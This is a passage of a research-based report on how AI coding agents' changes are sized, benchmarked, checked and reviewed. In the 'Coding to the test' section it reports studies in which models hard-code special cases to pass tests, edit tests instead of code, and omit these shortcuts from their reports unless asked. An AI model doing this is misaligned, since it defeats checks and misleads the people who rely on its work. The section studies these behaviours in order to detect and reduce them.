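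*The Dose Makes the Agent* (Destefanis, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) relates the size of a change to its chance of merging and to friction in review. According to Farrag's summary in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), larger changes were less likely to merge for every agent. Because the link holds within each agent's own pull requests, differences between agents can't explain it. Such differences could create a link in pooled data. Projects merge far fewer of Devin's pull requests than of Codex's, so if Devin also made larger changes, the pooled data would link size with rejection even if size made no difference.

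The size of a change may have a large effect on whether projects merge an agent's work. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, projects merged about 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests and 77.3% of their other ones. The security pull requests touched 30.3 files on average, compared with 15.4 for the others, and this difference explained most of the gap in merge rates in an analysis by size band. Size was probably not the only cause. The researchers think reviewers are also more cautious about security changes from agents, and the gap for human authors was only 4.3 points.

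These studies measure the size of the agent's answer, which may differ from the size of the task. An agent that misunderstands a two-line bug may rewrite a whole file, and if a maintainer rejects the change, the misunderstanding is as much the reason as the length. Agents also tend to write more code than people do. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that a quarter of AI-assisted commits added at least 114 lines, and that commits adding only one to five lines were 36% less common among AI-assisted commits than among human ones.

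Pull requests have grown as agents have spread. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request at a group of companies grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026, a 64% increase, which is less than the title suggests. DX attributes the growth to AI's verbosity, though teams may also have started giving agents bigger jobs. Either way, a rule limiting agents to changes of under 50 lines would have excluded more work in 2026 than in 2025.

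Developers also choose which tasks to give each agent. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers may use Codex more for simple, well-defined tasks, and that Devin's pull requests may attract more discussion because they need more revision. The data will understate the effect of size if developers reserve large tasks for an agent they trust, and overstate it if they assign large tasks without much thought.

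Larger changes generally did better on one measure in *VeeReview* (2026), which examined whether agents' changes came with matching verification, such as a test of the new behavior. The share with matching verification ranged from 13.3% to 38.0% across five size bands, rising with size until it fell in the largest. Part of the rise occurred because many small changes had nothing to match. The comparison was inapplicable to 52.9% of single-file pull requests but only 14.9% of those that changed 5 to 19 files. The result for the largest band is unreliable because the analysis had to cut off many of the longest changes.

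### Small changes in large codebases

A small patch can also be part of a very large codebase. Farrag tested whether reviewers of such changes have to supply more knowledge of the rest of the project, using 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 projects. A program searched the pre-change code for the names mentioned in each comment, then recorded whether any of them belonged to something the pull request had not touched. In one case, an agent had edited the documentation of a project called Phoenix, and the reviewer recommended giving more prominence to `async_evaluate_dataframe`, a function defined in another file.

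Such pointers appeared in 6.5% of the comments. For a project with ten times as many code files, the odds were 1.35 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.59), which would raise 6.5% to about 8.6%. A large codebase contains more names for a comment to match by accident, but Farrag estimated the rate of accidental matches and found that it did not explain the rise. Most of the rise was between projects with fewer than about 300 code files and those with up to 3,000.

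The program missed many pointers, so the true shares are probably higher. When Farrag corrected for the program's errors, the estimates became too imprecise to show that codebase size had any effect.

Human pull requests in the same projects showed a similar pattern. In the main analysis, the increase with codebase size was slightly steeper for agents, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for the month and for which agent wrote the change. A reviewer's knowledge of the project may matter more in large codebases, but there is no firm evidence that agents depend on it more than people do.

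### FrontierCode 2.0 and its stricter criteria

A benchmark can set larger tasks deliberately, so its results don't depend on which tasks developers choose to delegate. Cognition did this in FrontierCode 2.0, released on October 27, 2026. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and the codebases are 25% larger. As in earlier versions, a patch that fails one of the maintainers' blocking criteria scores zero. All eight models for which Cognition lists scores on both versions did worse on 2.0.

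| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 48% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 60% |

The weaker models' scores fell far more. The gap between the best and worst of these models was about 11 points on version 1.1 and 28 on version 2.0. A team that finds a cheap model nearly as good as an expensive one on small tasks should therefore test it again before using it for larger ones.

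It would be natural to conclude that larger tasks cost Opus 5.5 nine points and Grok 4.7 nineteen. But the tasks in version 2.0 also have 43% more blocking criteria, and a rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose a task has n blocking criteria and a patch meets each one with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of meeting them all is qⁿ. With 43% more criteria, it becomes

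q^(1.43n) = (qⁿ)^1.43

With Opus 5.5's score on version 1.1 as an estimate of qⁿ, the formula predicts a score of 0.546^1.43, or about 42%, on version 2.0. Opus 5.5 actually scored 45.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, compared with a prediction of 41%. The extra criteria alone could therefore explain the whole drop for the two best models, even if larger tasks were no harder for them. They can't explain all of it for the other models, because the formula predicts 35% for Grok 4.7 and 31% for Kimi K3, well above their actual scores of 28.6% and 17.7%.

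This calculation probably exaggerates the effect of the criteria, because they are not independent. A patch based on a misunderstanding is likely to fail several at once, and adding another criterion that it would also fail doesn't change the result. Some of the extra criteria may also exist because the tasks are larger, since a change to ten files can go wrong in more ways than a change to six. In that case, the effects of strictness and scope can't be fully separated.

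The mix of work changed too. Version 2.0 draws on 55% more projects and includes security patches and performance improvements. In open-source projects, agents were least successful at performance improvements, so including these tasks could lower scores whatever their size. A better test of the effect of size would compare small and large tasks of the same kind, from the same projects, judged by equally strict criteria.

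### Ten tasks from private companies

FrontierCode uses open-source projects, but much maintenance is done on companies' private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks in codebases licensed from companies. These include the code for an event-planning app with more than 200,000 users and for a financial service that processes bank statements. A single change can span several parts of an application, and agents sometimes need outside tools such as databases, Slack or a company's issue tracker.

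Eight agents attempted every task eight times each, for a total of 640 runs.

| Model and harness (September 2026) | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6, Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 16.2% |

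Even the best agents fail most of the time on this kind of work, and they can't rely on memorized answers because neither the code nor the solutions are public.

The ranking is much less certain. Fable 5.1's 38.8% is 31 successes in 80 runs, only four more than GPT-6 Astra. If all 80 runs were independent, the margin of error on Fable's score would be about 11 points either way. But repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. If an agent always succeeded or always failed on a given task, 80 runs would give no more information than ten, and the margin would be about 30 points. The real margin is probably between the two.

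Real-SWE also has no matching set of small tasks from the same companies. Some of the difficulty may come from unfamiliar code or unusual business rules, which would make small changes difficult too.

### Tasks that only look small

In one Real-SWE task, which sounds like an ordinary bug fix, invoices are going out without tax. The agent has to make sure every business on the platform charges the right amount and exempt customers pay none.

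Under the full instructions, the program must handle businesses that set their own tax rate, businesses that need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and businesses that charge no tax. It must contact the test or live version of that service depending on the business's account. If the service rejects an address, the program must report the problem and still issue the invoice. After a customer pays, it must report the sale to the tax service under the invoice's number. Invoices between European businesses must also show both parties' tax registrations.

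A patch could calculate every rate correctly and still file the sales under the wrong number. The invoices would look right, so the company might not discover the fault until it prepared its tax returns. Someone who estimated the job from a one-sentence description would miss most of the places where it could go wrong.

The instructions for that task list the requirements, but Cognition also tests for unwritten ones, using what it calls "thoroughness" criteria. These are conditions for correct behavior that an agent can reasonably infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a request describes a bug in one code path and the same bug exists in a sibling path, a thorough agent fixes both.

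Suppose a customer reports that an online shop's product page crashes for products without ratings. The code contains these two functions:

```python
def average_rating(product):
    return sum(product.ratings) / len(product.ratings)

def average_delivery_time(product):
    return sum(product.delivery_days) / len(product.delivery_days)
```

The first function divides by the number of ratings, so it fails when there are none. An agent could fix it in two lines, and a test with an unrated product would then pass. But the second function, which a different page uses, fails the same way for a product that nobody has ordered. The customer never saw that page, so their bug report doesn't mention the second failure, and a test based on the report won't catch it.

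An agent could find the second function by searching for other code that divides by a list's length. In a large codebase, that search might return a hundred results, and most of them might be safe because the list is never empty. The agent would have to check each one to decide which to change. The work would cover much of the codebase, but the final patch might be only four lines long, so patch size and human typing time would both understate the size of the task.

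Thoroughness can conflict with the requirement that a patch contain no edits nobody asked for. An extra edit counts as thoroughness if it repairs the same fault, so adding the missing check to the delivery function qualifies but renaming its variables doesn't. Real cases can be less clear, for example when the sibling path belongs to another team or a fix there would change behavior that customers rely on. An agent could then fix the reported path and list the others in the patch description so a maintainer can decide.

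FrontierCode's reference solutions start from changes that projects have already merged. While checking them, Cognition's reviewers and automated tools often found that the original human developers had also missed subtle cases. In version 2.0, 80% of the reference solutions differ from the merged change, up from 60% in version 1.0, although some of the differences may not be corrections. In one project, an agent auditing the tasks found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

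A large, demanding task can also come with instructions clear enough that the agent doesn't have to guess what the user wants. Cognition contrasts its own tasks with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark, in which the agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The instructions state which features the agent can leave out, how it should treat unusual values, and that the new version must be at least 5,000 times as fast in the timed tests.

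### What to settle before handing over a task

People can find much of the hidden work before an agent starts. A way to reproduce the fault is the most useful thing to give the agent. Google's early agent did much better on machine-reported bugs, which usually came with one, although those bugs were also simpler. Trying to write a reproduction also shows whether anyone understands the problem well enough to delegate it. For the billing task, the reproduction could be one invoice for each type of business, with the tax it should show.

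The request should also state which files or behavior the agent must leave alone and whether it should look for the same fault elsewhere. "Fix the crash for products without ratings, check for the same mistake in other averages, and don't change how the page looks" takes a few seconds longer to write than the first clause alone. The added clauses direct the agent to similar code that may have the same fault and give the reviewer a standard for judging extra edits.

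The third thing to settle is the test for success. Latitude's *benchmarking frontier models as coding agents* describes a small experiment which suggests that a good test can matter more than the choice of model. When the models had tests to run, all of them solved every task, although the most expensive cost 14 times as much as the cheapest. When the tests were hidden, the models differed on one subtle bug. The GPT-5.6 models solved it every time, while no Claude model solved it more than 5 times out of 13. Agents based on Claude had written the tasks, which may have biased the results, and one bug is too little evidence to rank the models.

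The test must cover what the user cares about. In the shop example, an agent given only a test for unrated products could pass it and leave the second function broken. Adding a product with no orders to the test would expose the fault. For a refactoring, the test might be a search for remaining callers of the old function, since agents often leave old code behind.

If nobody can describe a test for the whole task, splitting it up may help. The billing job could become separate changes for the businesses' own rates, the outside tax service and the reports of paid sales, each with its own test. But in the study by Ma and colleagues, agents duplicated more existing code as a series of related tasks went on, so someone still has to look at the combined result.

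### Written project instructions

Teams often put information that applies to every task in a file, commonly called `AGENTS.md`, that the agent reads at the start of a session. The file might explain how to run the tests or where new code belongs. Farrag summarizes two 2026 studies of whether such files help. *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, found that they made little difference to success on benchmarks and raised costs. *Toward Instructions-as-Code*, by Arabat and Sayagh, found that after a file was added, the merge rate rose in some projects and fell in others.

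The cost rises because the harness resends the instructions to the model at every step. The small effect on success is harder to interpret, because benchmarks graded by tests give no credit for following a project's naming rules or putting a function in the right file. Instructions about these things could please maintainers without raising the score. The mixed merge rates are a more direct warning that the instructions may not help, but projects that add such a file may also be changing how they use agents in other ways.

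The information in the files may also not be what agents need. According to Farrag, the files most often cover testing, conventions, implementation details and architecture. But when reviewers point to code outside a change, they usually name something specific, such as an existing function. A general instruction to reuse existing code doesn't tell an agent that `async_evaluate_dataframe` exists. A short list of existing functions and their purposes might help more, as it seemed to in the study by Ma and colleagues.

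Farrag suggests that projects search their past reviews for the items reviewers name most often and consider adding them to the file. Someone would need to read the results first, because the search also picks up names that reviewers mention only in passing. Rules that apply throughout the codebase, such as which modules may depend on which, can go into automated checks instead, so the project doesn't rely on the agent to follow them.

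## Checking an agent's change before it is merged

An automated check applies to every patch, while an instruction file works only if the agent follows it. But every check passes some incorrect patches and fails some correct ones. How much a team can trust a passing patch depends on both error rates and on how often the agent writes correct patches.

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 80 of them are right. If a check passes 98% of the right patches and 30% of the wrong ones, about 78 right patches and 6 wrong ones get through, so the share of wrong patches falls from 20% to about 7%. A second check with the same pass rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, would leave about 77 right patches and 2 wrong ones, or about 2% wrong. Together the two checks would discard about three right patches.

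A patch that passes the same check is much less likely to be right if it comes from a weaker agent. If only 11 of the 100 patches were right, about 11 right and 27 wrong ones would pass, so 71% of the passing patches would be wrong.

### A test that fails on the old code

The first check is a test that reproduces the reported bug. It should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) shows why the failure on the old code matters, using a program that formats dates wrongly for some countries. An agent could write a test that confirms only that the output is text, and that test would pass both before and after the fix.

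Xu and Wu asked GPT-5.6 Sol to fix 110 bugs, recorded the checks it ran after it began editing, and reran each check on the original code. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46% also passed on the original code, so those checks could not detect the bug. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch although none of the passing checks they could compare could detect the bug.

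Rerunning the checks took a median of 11 seconds per run. When the harness returned the results to the agent, the share of submissions without a useful check fell to 13.6%. But the agent fixed about as many bugs as before (66.8%, compared with 65.9%), so the main benefit to a team is knowing which patches lack evidence. FrontierCode requires such a check for some tasks. It runs the agent's tests on the original code and fails the patch if they pass.

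A test that fails on the old code may be failing for a reason other than the reported bug, as *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A wrong fix can also pass the test. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) lists several ways this happens, including hiding the symptom, fixing only part of the bug and handling only the input used in the test.

Some of these tests are too strict instead. In Xu and Wu's experiment, 26.9% of the checks that failed on the old code and passed on the agent's patch also failed on the developer's own fix. They depended on details of the agent's solution, so they might later fail on correct code if the project kept them. Someone should read a new test before adding it to the project. A pure refactoring doesn't change what the code does, so it can't be checked with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

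### The existing tests

Next, the team runs the project's existing tests to look for regressions. How many regressions the tests catch depends on how much of the changed code they run. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured this coverage for merged pull requests by agents from 2025. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents added in Java projects, but only 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the new lines.

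If a project's tests don't run the changed lines, passing them shows only that the patch did not break something elsewhere. Even a line that the tests run may be wrong, because a test can run a line without checking its result.

Existing tests can also become outdated. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which Claude Code and two other agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behavior. The agents were responding to failures, which these tests didn't produce.

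### Tests that agents write

Agents can fill some of these gaps by adding tests. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* that the share of agents' pull requests that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Part of the rise came from a change in which agents people used. All the January pull requests were from Devin. The share with test changes stayed at around a third for Devin, while for Codex it rose from 31% in May to 58% in July. Among bug fixes alone, the share with test changes ranged from 27% for Cursor to 46% for Copilot.

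Newer data from Milanese and colleagues cover 114,134 pull requests that Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. About 60% changed test code, whether or not an agent had helped. But projects differ in how much they test. For changes of the same size within the same project, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent had helped. Agents' pull requests added tests more often than human ones did, and modified or deleted tests less often.

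An agent's tests may not cover the code it changed. Dipongkor and colleagues found that agents' tests raised the coverage of new code in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests that included tests and 22.5% of the Python ones. In Java, existing tests often already covered the new code in full. In Python, most of the pull requests without a gain added tests that ran other code. The largest gap was in error-handling code, where tests missed more than 80% of the new lines in both languages.

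Another way to judge tests is to plant small faults in the code and measure the share that the tests catch, called the mutation score. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), the average score was 75% for Claude's tests, 65% for Cursor's, 55% for Codex's and 57% for human-written tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) used the same method and found that Claude's Python tests were no weaker than those written by people.

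Tests as good as the average human's can still have large gaps. Raghavendra and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to test a function that processes incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document manager. When they replaced the whole function with a single line, `return 0`, the agent's tests still passed. The tests used messages the program had already processed, for which the correct result is also 0. Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents usually test what the code should do and rarely test what it should not do or what should stay the same.

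### Coding to the test

An agent that can see the tests may also write code that passes them without solving the problem. Suppose an online shop takes 10% off an order when it should take 15%, and the test expects an $80 order to cost $68. A patch that returns 68 whenever the total is 80 would pass. A second test with a different total would catch this, particularly if the agent had not seen that test.

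*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on short programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, because the tests contradicted either the description or each other. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of these tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%, always by adding a special case to fit the tests. The study was small, and models probably do this much less often on ordinary bugs, which do have an honest solution.

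Sonnet 5.5 passed 22 of 60 tasks with the standard instructions. Adding one sentence to the instructions reduced this to 6 when the model was told that a person would review the work, and to 1 when it was told not to write special cases for the tests. It still solved as many of the ordinary tasks.

Asking the agent for a final report also helped. In all 55 reports on special-cased solutions in the study's main experiment, the agent admitted what it had done, but Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it unless asked. A language model that read the record of each run also caught all 55, while a set of fixed rules caught 27.

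Agents sometimes change the tests instead of the code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists edits to tests, expected outputs and the software that runs the tests among the behaviors to watch for. A team can reduce this risk by running its own copy of the tests and requiring a person to approve any change to an existing test. Reviewing these changes should not add much work, since agents modify and delete tests less often than people do.

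### Build, style and size limits

Building the program and running a style checker catches missing imports, mismatched types and untidy formatting. These checks take little extra work because the project usually has them already and the agent can correct most failures without help. However, they don't show whether the program does the right thing.

Limits on which files and how many lines an agent may change catch work that nobody asked for. FrontierCode can also limit how much the code grows overall and require the agent to delete certain files, which is useful for refactoring because agents often leave the old code in place.

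A patch can meet a size limit and still be wrong. The faulty request in Cloudflare's cleanup job was a single line and would have met almost any limit. Limits can also block a good patch, such as one that fixes the same bug in a second file, so sending an oversized patch to a person is often better than rejecting it automatically.

### Discarding unpromising bugs and weak patches

If an agent fails on most bugs, even its patches that pass the tests may not be worth a developer's time. In Google's 2025 test on 174 human-reported bugs, discarding patches that failed to build or failed the related tests raised the success rate only from 11% to 14%.

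Cambronero and colleagues added two filters. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and estimates whether the agent can fix the bug. It looks for a clear problem, a precise location in the code, a simple expected fix and a way to reproduce the failure. After the agent finishes, a second model describes what a correct fix should do, using the report and the original code but not the human solution. It then judges the patch against that description and gives a confidence score.

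| Filters applied | Bugs left | Success rate of one patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Bug filter | 39 | 21% |
| Bug filter and yes-or-no patch filter | 33 | 29% |
| Bug filter and top 25% of patches by confidence | 25 | 35% |
| Bug filter and top 10% of patches by confidence | 12 | 53% |

The filters that raise the success rate also reject some correct fixes. With 20 attempts per bug, the agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once, but by the published rates, only about 17 of those got through the first filter. Strict filters would suit a team with little time for review, but not one that wants as many bugs fixed as possible.

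Giving the model that filters patches a written description of a correct fix reduced the share of wrong patches it accepted from 64% to 28%. Accepting only the top 10% of patches by confidence reduced that share to 4%.

The patch filter helped less when there was already a good test. On 50 machine-reported bugs that came with a reproduction test, half of the patches that passed the test were correct, and the strictest version of the filter raised this to 62%. But if a developer looked at four patches that had passed the test, there was a 74% chance that at least one was correct.

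*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes a later version of Google's system that still uses both filters. This version sends developers at most one patch per bug.

### Review by a second model

A model can also review a pull request as a colleague would, by reading the change and commenting on possible faults. Yang, He and colleagues tested this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), using 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people later found, but the reviewing agent was not told this.

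Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, at an average cost of $2.97 and in about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna found 78% as many bugs as Opus 5 for about a fifth of the cost.

Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and Opus 5 found 79.6% of those. It also found 64.2% of the other half, which people had discovered only after the merge. This second figure better measures what a model adds to human review. Yang and colleagues report that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, which is the human half plus 64.2% of the rest. The total would be different for a project whose reviewers catch more or less than half of the bugs.

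Agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that a reviewer could not see in the changed lines alone. They also did worse on pull requests that fixed bugs, perhaps because they focused on whether the fix worked and overlooked new faults. On private code from a large company, the detection rate fell by up to 25.5%. Agents reviewed mostly by reading and ran code in fewer than 10% of their turns.

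The study does not measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, and a developer has to read all of them to find the one that matters. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined comments by review tools from 2025 on 98 pull requests that no person had reviewed and that projects closed without merging. In 60.2% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments concerned something important, such as a crash, a security hole or a design problem. The researchers identified important comments mainly by keywords, so they may have missed some that were worded differently.

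Projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only automated tools had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. People may not have commented on a pull request because nobody wanted the change, so poor automated comments need not be the cause of the lower rate.

Developers at OpenAI seem happier with their AI reviewer. Trębacz (2025) reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a model reviews every internal pull request and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. These reactions don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. The reviewer did much better with access to the whole codebase than with the changed lines alone.

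The second agent in Devin Oncall reviews a diagnosis instead of a patch. It works alongside the main agent, reading its recent reasoning, commands and results. It looks for weak causal claims and for cases where the main agent has confused the trigger of a failure with the underlying problem. Rachleff and colleagues do not report results with and without this reviewer, so its contribution to Devin Oncall's high scores is unknown.

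### When two checks make the same mistake

A second check reduces the share of wrong patches to 2% only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose the request is "free delivery on orders over $50". An agent might write this function and test:

```python
def free_delivery(total):
    return total >= 50

def test_free_delivery():
    assert free_delivery(50)
    assert not free_delivery(49)
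```

The test passes, but the code and the test are both wrong because they treat an order of exactly $50 as over $50. The agent misread the request and wrote both from that misreading. A second model that checks only whether the code and the test agree will miss the error.

This table continues the earlier example, in which 78 correct patches and 6 wrong ones passed the first check. The second check, like the first, passes 98% of the correct patches.

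| Share of the 6 wrong patches that pass the second check | Wrong patches left | Share of remaining patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent mistakes) | 1.8 | 2.3% |
| 70% (partly shared mistakes) | 4.2 | 5.2% |
| 100% (the same mistakes) | 6.0 | 7.2% |

In the last row, the second check catches nothing and still discards one or two good patches. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family are closer to this case because they share training and blind spots.

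Experiments confirm that seeing faulty code can bias the tests a model writes for it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty solutions to short programming tasks and asked five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write tests for them. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when it saw only the task description. Showing a model both the description and the code was hardly better than showing it the code alone.

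A mistake in the request can also make an agent's tests less likely to catch an error. In *Verification Trap* (2026), models falsely told that a list was sorted wrote fewer of the unsorted-list tests that could have exposed the error. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found that in 28.5% of failed solutions to engineering problems, the code and the agent's own checks shared an error or an unchecked assumption.

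*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a separate agent helps only if it does not adopt the first agent's interpretation, which could happen if it reads that agent's code or explanation. The paper leaves open, as a question for experiments, whether a fresh session is enough or the second agent must also use a different model. The same model can sometimes be an effective checker. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet 5.5 caught every special case it had written. However, the model could recognize those shortcuts as wrong, whereas a model that misreads a request may misread it again when checking the change.

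A team can make its checks more independent by having one session write tests from the request before another writes the code. The reviewer should get the original request and the codebase, not just the author's description of the change, since Yang and colleagues found that reviewing agents sometimes trusted misleading descriptions. If the request is ambiguous, getting an example from the person who wrote it is more useful than adding a third model. For instance, "We charge for delivery on an order of exactly $50" would settle the question above.

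### Human reading

A person who knows what the change is for can notice that the agent misunderstood the task, even when every automated check has missed it. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, people were better than agents at finding code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs. Having a person read the change is the most expensive check, so some companies reserve it for riskier changes.

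Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that decides which changes can skip human review. It handles changes from people and simple scripts as well as from AI agents. For a type of task that agents do repeatedly, such as removing unused code, the checks run roughly as follows:

1. The task type must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, and engineers must seldom have rejected or reversed its changes. There is also a daily limit on the number of changes.
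2. A model trained to predict incidents gives each change a risk score. For task types with a good record, the change must be among the safest 50%. For others, it must be among the safest 20%.
3. A language model reads the code. It must find only safe kinds of change, such as formatting or added tests, and be at least 8 out of 10 confident.
4. The change must pass a final set of automated checks before RADAR merges it.

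RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. The changes it merged were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR handles only the changes that looked safest from the start, so these rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do. A fairer test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the two halves.

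### Gradual release and automatic rollback

The last check is to release the change gradually after the merge and automatically restore the old version if errors rise. This can catch faults that appear only with real data and traffic, but it slows the release and causes some harm to the first users.

A canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version first, is more likely to catch a fault that occurs often. Suppose an online shop handles a million requests an hour and sends 1% of them to the new version. A fault that breaks one request in 200 would cause about 50 errors in the first hour, enough to trigger a rollback if errors are normally rare. A fault that breaks one request in 50,000 would probably cause none in that hour, but about 20 an hour after full release.

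Monitoring also misses faults that produce no errors, such as an invoice with the wrong tax. A rollback restores the old code but not deleted data. A job like Cloudflare's cleanup therefore needs its own safeguard, such as a cap on how many records it can delete before a person confirms the list is right.

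## How much human review small and large changes need

Automated checks discard many faulty patches, but a person often still has to read the rest, which can use up the time the agent saved. It is easy to count how much review a change receives but harder to establish how much it needs, because that depends on how likely the change is to be wrong, how easily a reader could tell, and how much harm a mistake would do. For example, the one-line request behind Cloudflare's February 2026 outage was reviewed, but evidently not well enough, while a corrected typo may get three comments even though it needs none.

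### The review that agents' pull requests receive

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the recorded reviews of the 33,596 pull requests by agents in AIDev's more popular projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review by anyone, human or automated. Automated reviewers alone handled another 22.7%, so 84% had no recorded human participation. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite the 61.4% figure as the share without human review, but it leaves out the pull requests that only automated reviewers handled.

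The data also includes human pull requests from some of the projects, which allows a fairer comparison. The percentages below are shares of all pull requests in each group, calculated from the published counts.

| Recorded review | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Automated only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
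| Human only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Human and automated | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. In the remaining projects, 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review. The high overall share without a recorded review is therefore probably due more to how those projects work than to reviewers neglecting agents' code in particular.

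In the shared projects, about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a style error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests.

These counts miss any reading that leaves no record. A maintainer may study a patch, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues had to class that pull request as unreviewed. The developer who ran the agent may also have read the patch before opening the pull request. The counts can also overstate review, because a comment that says only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counts as human review.

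*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) similarly reports review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests by agents, or 22%. Farrag cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had no comments on specific lines of code, whether an agent or a person had written it. Most pull requests get little written review, as they did before agents began writing them.

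### What reviewers ask for

Review comments give some idea of what agents' changes lack. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used a language model to sort 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests into twelve themes. The model's labels matched a human's for 79% of a test sample.

The most common theme, at 38.5%, was whether the code did the right thing, including requests for missing features. Restructuring and removing redundant code came next, at 14.0%, followed by documentation (11.4%), style (10.3%) and requests to undo something (10.0%). Security accounted for 2.9%.

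Automated reviewers probably wrote some of these comments. Haider and Zimmermann do not describe removing them, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments in the data Duma and colleagues used. The themes may therefore reflect what review tools flag as much as what people care about.

The themes also varied with the outcome. Documentation was the main theme in 12.5% of the accepted pull requests and 6.4% of the rejected ones. Security was the main theme in 3.1% of the accepted ones and 5.6% of the rejected ones. Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers ask for better documentation and style when they already think the core of a change is sound. They tested many themes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

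The edits developers make before merging a change also show what it needed. Watanabe and colleagues examined these edits in 214 pull requests from Claude Code in early 2025 that needed revision. Besides bug fixes and documentation changes, 27.1% of the pull requests needed refactoring, and people added new features to 15.4%. In one case, a reviewer cleaned up unused or misordered imports and unused error variables. An automated style checker can find faults like these, so a person's time is better used on the missing features.

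A reviewer may also have to know code that the change doesn't touch. In Farrag's study, 6.5% of the comments on agents' pull requests pointed to such code, and the share was higher in larger codebases. In a project called em, one reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function already existed in a file the agent had not changed.

Farrag checked the program that found these references against a sample of 600 comments. On agents' pull requests, the program found about 59% of the true references, and about 82% of those it reported were correct. These rates suggest that the true share is closer to 9% than 6.5%. In about two thirds of the confirmed cases on agents' pull requests, the reviewer directed the contributor to look at, reuse, follow or update the referenced item.

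Owners, members and collaborators probably know the project better than other reviewers, but they made such comments no more often. Some of the knowledge behind these comments may be available to anyone who searches the code, including a second agent.

### Predicting the effort

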